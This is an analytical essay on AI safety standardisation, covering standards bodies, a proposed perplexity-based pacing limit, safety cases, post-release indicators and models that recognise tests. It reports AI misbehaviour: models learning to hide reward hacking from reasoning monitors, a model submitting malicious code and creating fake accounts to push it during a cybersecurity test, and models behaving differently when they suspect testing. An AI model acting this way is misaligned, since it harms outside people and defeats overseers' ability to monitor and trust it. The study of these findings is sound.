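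Participation in standards work is unequal. One interviewee contrasted company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Influence also depends on interest in taking part. Several developers of advanced models, including OpenAI, were largely absent because their products work well without an international standard.

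The process is slow, with ISO projects taking 18, 24 or 36 months. Some interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because some newcomers could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the group had almost settled.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should standardise well-established "trailing-edge" matters, such as how a company manages risk, while newer organisations, such as the consortium MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, should write the detailed tests. TR 5469 supports the first part of this advice, since it recommended particular defences that researchers had already broken. But distribution shift was a well-established problem for twenty years before a safety standard covered it, so choosing older subjects does not by itself make committees prompt. The newer organisations are faster partly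 because they work closely with AI companies, so having them write the detailed tests could give those companies more control over what a model must do to pass.

The study's evidence concerns only fairness, which depends on values more than most subjects do. Experts from different countries might agree more easily on how to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

### Voluntary work in the United States

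The US standards institute NIST published a general framework for managing AI risk in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Neither document is binding. NIST's AI Safety Institute also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. In June 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more responsibility for working with industry on voluntary standards.

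NIST has also tried to speed up the formal process. In its "zero drafts" project, it collects comments on an early text from a wide range of people, then offers the text to a standards body. Roberts and Ziosi recommend building on this approach, though some civil society experts told them that only full committee members have real influence. A public first draft could at least reduce the advantage companies get from supplying the first draft themselves.

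The government has otherwise relied on agreements with companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) described the vice president's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

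### A finding that became practice without a standard

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps developers catch reward hacking, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. If the reasoning mentions the shortcut, it seems natural to penalise the model for it during training.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI team trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a second model spotted cheating in its reasoning. The first model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. The paper advises developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

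Google follows the same practice. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, illustrate the reason with a training run in which such a penalty had reached the model's reasoning by accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
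| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think training had made the model more honest. If the second row reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes only from a small run that was not part of any released model, but it agrees with OpenAI's earlier experiment.

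Google published this account 19 months after OpenAI's paper, and may have adopted the practice earlier. Research on adversarial examples took seven years to reach even the stage of guidance. The reasoning finding was easier to adopt because developers give up little by avoiding the penalty, and because they lose a useful tool when a model hides its reasoning. A test that might delay a product would have met more resistance.

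Practice without a standard has weaknesses too. Google's penalty was an accident, and no outside rule required the company to look for such accidents or report them. Leaving the reasoning alone also does not guarantee that it is informative. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but outsiders did not know this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

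### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure on which several companies could base a shared limit. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is pretraining. If the model gives the i-th token of a test text the probability pᵢ, its loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. If it improves to one in ten, its perplexity falls to 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

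In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman linked the proposal to the companies' promise in the White House accord.

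Perplexity is a single number that developers already calculate, and it remains useful after models solve every problem in a benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure and wanted other companies to do the same. He also noticed a serious limitation in OpenAI's data, which showed similar perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite nearly three years of progress between them. A limit set just below that level would not have stopped either model.

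Most of that progress came after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with the company's loss figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the details.

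His first objection is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's models on a combined score of their abilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

As the limit tightened, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It would probably achieve less, because companies would put more effort into the stages it did not restrict.

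Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this, but a change in how the model divides text into tokens would be harder to judge because a company might have an honest reason for it.

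The third objection is directly about safety. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Google's accidental penalty illustrates how easily such training can teach a model the wrong lesson.

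Kaplan wants to track three more things alongside loss: the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested related measures, including how well people oversee AI agents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) also treats monitoring and AI's share of research as at least as important as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan's additions would cover more of the danger, but they are harder to define than loss, and two companies could measure evasion of monitoring in quite different ways.

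Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could solve the comparison problem with a shared set of test texts. They also warn that companies could keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended. They still favour the proposal, because extending a limit that companies have already accepted, even a flawed one, is easier than starting without one. Nobody has yet specified the value of the first limit, the milestone that would lift it or the body that would decide whether a company had crossed it.

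## What carries over from cars and machines to general-purpose models

AI companies and researchers have already borrowed the safety case from older industries. Other practices that might carry over are monitoring indicators after release, revising standards more quickly, putting general and detailed requirements in separate parts, and paying researchers who draft standards. Each worked for cars or machines under particular conditions, some of which do not hold for a language model.

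### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier" models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of these models should argue for safety as other industries do. It sorted the possible arguments into four categories, the simplest being that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a frontier model. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. No test can measure a probability that small, so the developer uses evaluations to argue that the model lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The case allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, after which the developer must write a new one.

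A more capable model needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical AI assistant. Testers try to get harmful requests past the assistant's safeguards, and the developer records how many hours they need. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much the assistant would help a novice who has less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, most novices gain little from it.

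Safety engineers have objected to how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli (who also worked on AMLAS) and Morgan (2026) point out that most frontier safety cases start after development, when the developer looks for dangerous behaviour and reports finding none. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on test results. They want a frontier safety case to begin before training, for example with the choice of training data.

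This criticism is fair but hard to act on. An engineer can trace a detector's failure to detect wheelchair users to photographs missing from its training data, but developers of language models often can't say which training decision produced a behaviour. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) conceded that a safety case covering all risks over a frontier model's whole life "does not seem feasible today".

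Another objection is that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues quote this criticism in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, attribute it to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. The same problem arose with UL 4600, and its long lists of prompts were a partial remedy. No outside body maintains an equivalent list for frontier developers.

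Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases prevent accidents, even in older industries. Most practitioners still consider the method effective.

### Indicators after release

Safety performance indicators carry over well in principle. In the 2025 misuse case, the testers keep attacking the safeguards after release, using methods from social media and black markets. The developer updates the risk estimate and must respond before the estimate passes the threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume a response takes a month. The number of hours needed to evade the safeguards would meet Koopman's definition of an indicator.

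Counting harm in actual use is more difficult. A driverless taxi's lidar works independently of its camera, so it can detect pedestrians the camera missed. Many monitors for language models instead read the model's own reasoning, which can mislead them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that the company's monitor would probably have missed because the model justified its actions in its reasoning.

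An independent record worked better in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to push for its approval. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers. A standard could require at least one indicator that does not depend on the model's account of its actions.

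### Revision, separate parts and paid drafters

UL can revise UL 4600 at any time. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the committee limits the disruption by making changes sparingly and letting developers claim conformity with an older version during a transition period. A standard for language models would need a similar arrangement, or developers would spend much of their time rewriting safety cases.

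But standards bodies don't always revise a standard when they are allowed to. UL 4600, for example, has not had a new edition since 2023. Roberts and Ziosi also warn that even ISO's faster procedures, including the publicly available specification, are slow compared with AI development. They add that these procedures make it easier for companies to capture the result, because fewer people scrutinise the text.

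ISO (2026) plans to put general requirements and particular methods in separate parts of the ISO 8800 series, which would let a committee revise only what has changed. For language models, a general part could require developers to test whether safeguards withstand attack, and a separate part could describe the current attacks. Roberts and Ziosi favour such a division. They argue that a standard for a shipping container can include every dimension the manufacturer needs, but that methods for testing advanced AI change too quickly for a standard to be as complete.

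The danger is that the general part of a standard is issued without the detailed parts. A company can then meet a duty to "test adequately" by running an easy test and documenting it at length. It is also unclear who would write the detailed parts. The consortium MLCommons has a formal link to the ISO/IEC AI committee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that links between standards bodies and government AI safety institutes were weak.

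They also recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, because few such grants exist. Burton's and Koopman's work supports the idea that researchers who help draft a standard can get research into it. The grants would have to last because newcomers take a long time to learn the process. But researchers may favour their own methods, as companies do. A committee could reduce this risk by paying a second researcher to look for errors in the draft.

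### No stated function and no fixed domain

SOTIF engineers compare what a car does with what its designers intended. Burton could therefore write a guarantee for a pedestrian detector, whose intended function is specific, but nobody can write a similar one for a general-purpose model that drafts letters, debugs software and discusses divorce.

Developers usually replace the intended function with a list of harms to prevent. This can work for a few extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, but the boundaries of the list are arbitrary. The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues covered catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches such a threshold. A model that flatters distressed users could harm many people without ever reaching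 it.

A language model also lacks a bounded operational design domain. Buhl and colleagues accept that the "operational context" in a frontier safety case will often be open-ended use by many people, and they define it mainly by who has access and which safeguards are running. A carmaker whose detector fails in fog can keep the system switched off in fog. A model's developer can block a dangerous subject, but the safeguards first have to detect it in any language and however the user disguises the request.

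Control over use varies more. A company that runs a model on its own servers has better control than a carmaker in one respect, because it can correct every copy at once. In the 2025 misuse case, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, bans accounts and can restrict access in an emergency. Other companies may still build products on the model and give it tools its developer never tested. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their safety case.

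### One harmful response in a million

Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot responds harmfully to no more than one prompt in a million. The developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure to show this at 95% confidence, by the 3/p rule. It draws three million prompts at random from last month's traffic, and the model gives no harmful response.

The claim then holds for that model and last month's traffic, if the developer's grading program catches every harmful response. If the program misses half of them, the test rules out only harmful-response rates above two in a million.

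Next month's prompts will differ from the ones tested. Suppose one in 100,000 of last month's prompts concerned a new kind of software, and the model responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts. The test would include about 30 of them, with a 74% chance that none produces a harmful response. If the software then becomes popular and its share rises to one prompt in 1,000, the unchanged model will give ten harmful responses per million prompts on this subject alone, ten times the limit. Testing 300 million of last month's prompts would have measured that month's rate of harmful responses more precisely, but not the rate after the software became popular.

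Users who want a harmful response cause a bigger problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If each rewording of a request has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, someone who tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A script can try them quickly. The user can then post the successful prompt online, where thousands of people may copy it. Their attempts are not independent, and the rate of harmful responses depends on how widely the prompt spreads.

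When users try to evade a model's safeguards, the hours needed to succeed are a better measure than a failure rate. However, using this measure assumes that the testers hired to stand in for those users are at least as skilled and persistent as they are.

### Models that recognise tests

A pedestrian detector processes an image the same way in a test as on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests because people had programmed them to, but language models can often recognise tests without such programming.

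*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

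A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may still behave as it would in real use. More realistic tests are also possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

AISI's investigation of the July incident shows why recognition matters. The researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' reasoning to see why other attempts stopped.

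| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
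| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further where an attack is easier. An assessor who saw only the percentages would miss this and treat the last two models alike.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the drop, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

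A model that recognises it is being tested can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats everything as fake may attack more freely. AISI still advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, because models also mistake real people for fake ones.

Asking a model about its behavior cannot replace observing it. In replays of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. These experiments cover only cybersecurity tasks with some safety filters switched off, so they do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

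A safety case can at least make explicit the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, as the 2025 misuse case does. A standard could require developers to support this assumption by reporting, beside each safety result, how often the model's output indicated that it might be in a test. A low rate would still be weak evidence, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

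### Fourteen months against thirty-nine

Rapid AI progress adds to these difficulties. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

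That took 14 months, while ISO/PAS 8800 took 39. Suppose a committee had started drafting a rule in July 2025 that exempted models scoring below 50% on a similar test of dangerous skills. If those skills had improved as quickly, the exemption could have covered every model when drafting began but none of the leading ones by the time the rule came out.

The comparison is mainly a reason to keep particular tests and scores out of a document that takes years to change. Some requirements stay useful for longer. For example, developers will still need to keep test data separate from training data, whatever the next model can do. The comparison is also limited because mathematical ability doesn't measure danger.

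### Standardise now or wait

Buhl and colleagues explain why fixing rules early is risky. Experts have little confidence about which precise measures will make frontier models safe, and a rule that turns out to be poor is hard to replace. Companies also have little reason to do more than the rule requires.

For example, an earlier benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on their scale, because different models respond best to different questions. If a standard had prescribed the five questions, some models would have seemed less able to recognise tests than they were, and assessors would have trusted those models' safety results too much.

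Waiting to set standards leaves companies to decide what counts as safe. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers in other industries derive safety requirements from established standards and regulations, but frontier AI developers have none to draw on. They suggest creating an equivalent of safety integrity levels, so that companies could base their own capability and safety levels on shared definitions. But they oppose turning the arguments in safety cases into rigid rules, because a safety case has to change with the system.

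A standard like UL 4600 prescribes no technology, so it avoids locking one in, but it also sets no pass mark. For language models, such a standard would require companies to explain their decisions but would not limit the risk they may accept.

The strongest case for acting now is for requirements to measure and disclose. A committee could require developers to report how long their safeguards withstand skilled attackers and how often their models treat a situation as a possible test, and put the measurement methods in a part of the standard that it revises every year. If a method proves weak, the developer has wasted some effort and published a misleading number, which other researchers can challenge.

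Limits on the results are harder to justify for now, because the next model may make the measure meaningless. A committee could have each limit expire after perhaps a year, so that a bad one would not last. But then companies that wanted no limit could just delay its renewal. The committee could prevent this by keeping the old limit in force until members agreed on a new one, though it would then sometimes be enforcing a number that no longer meant much.
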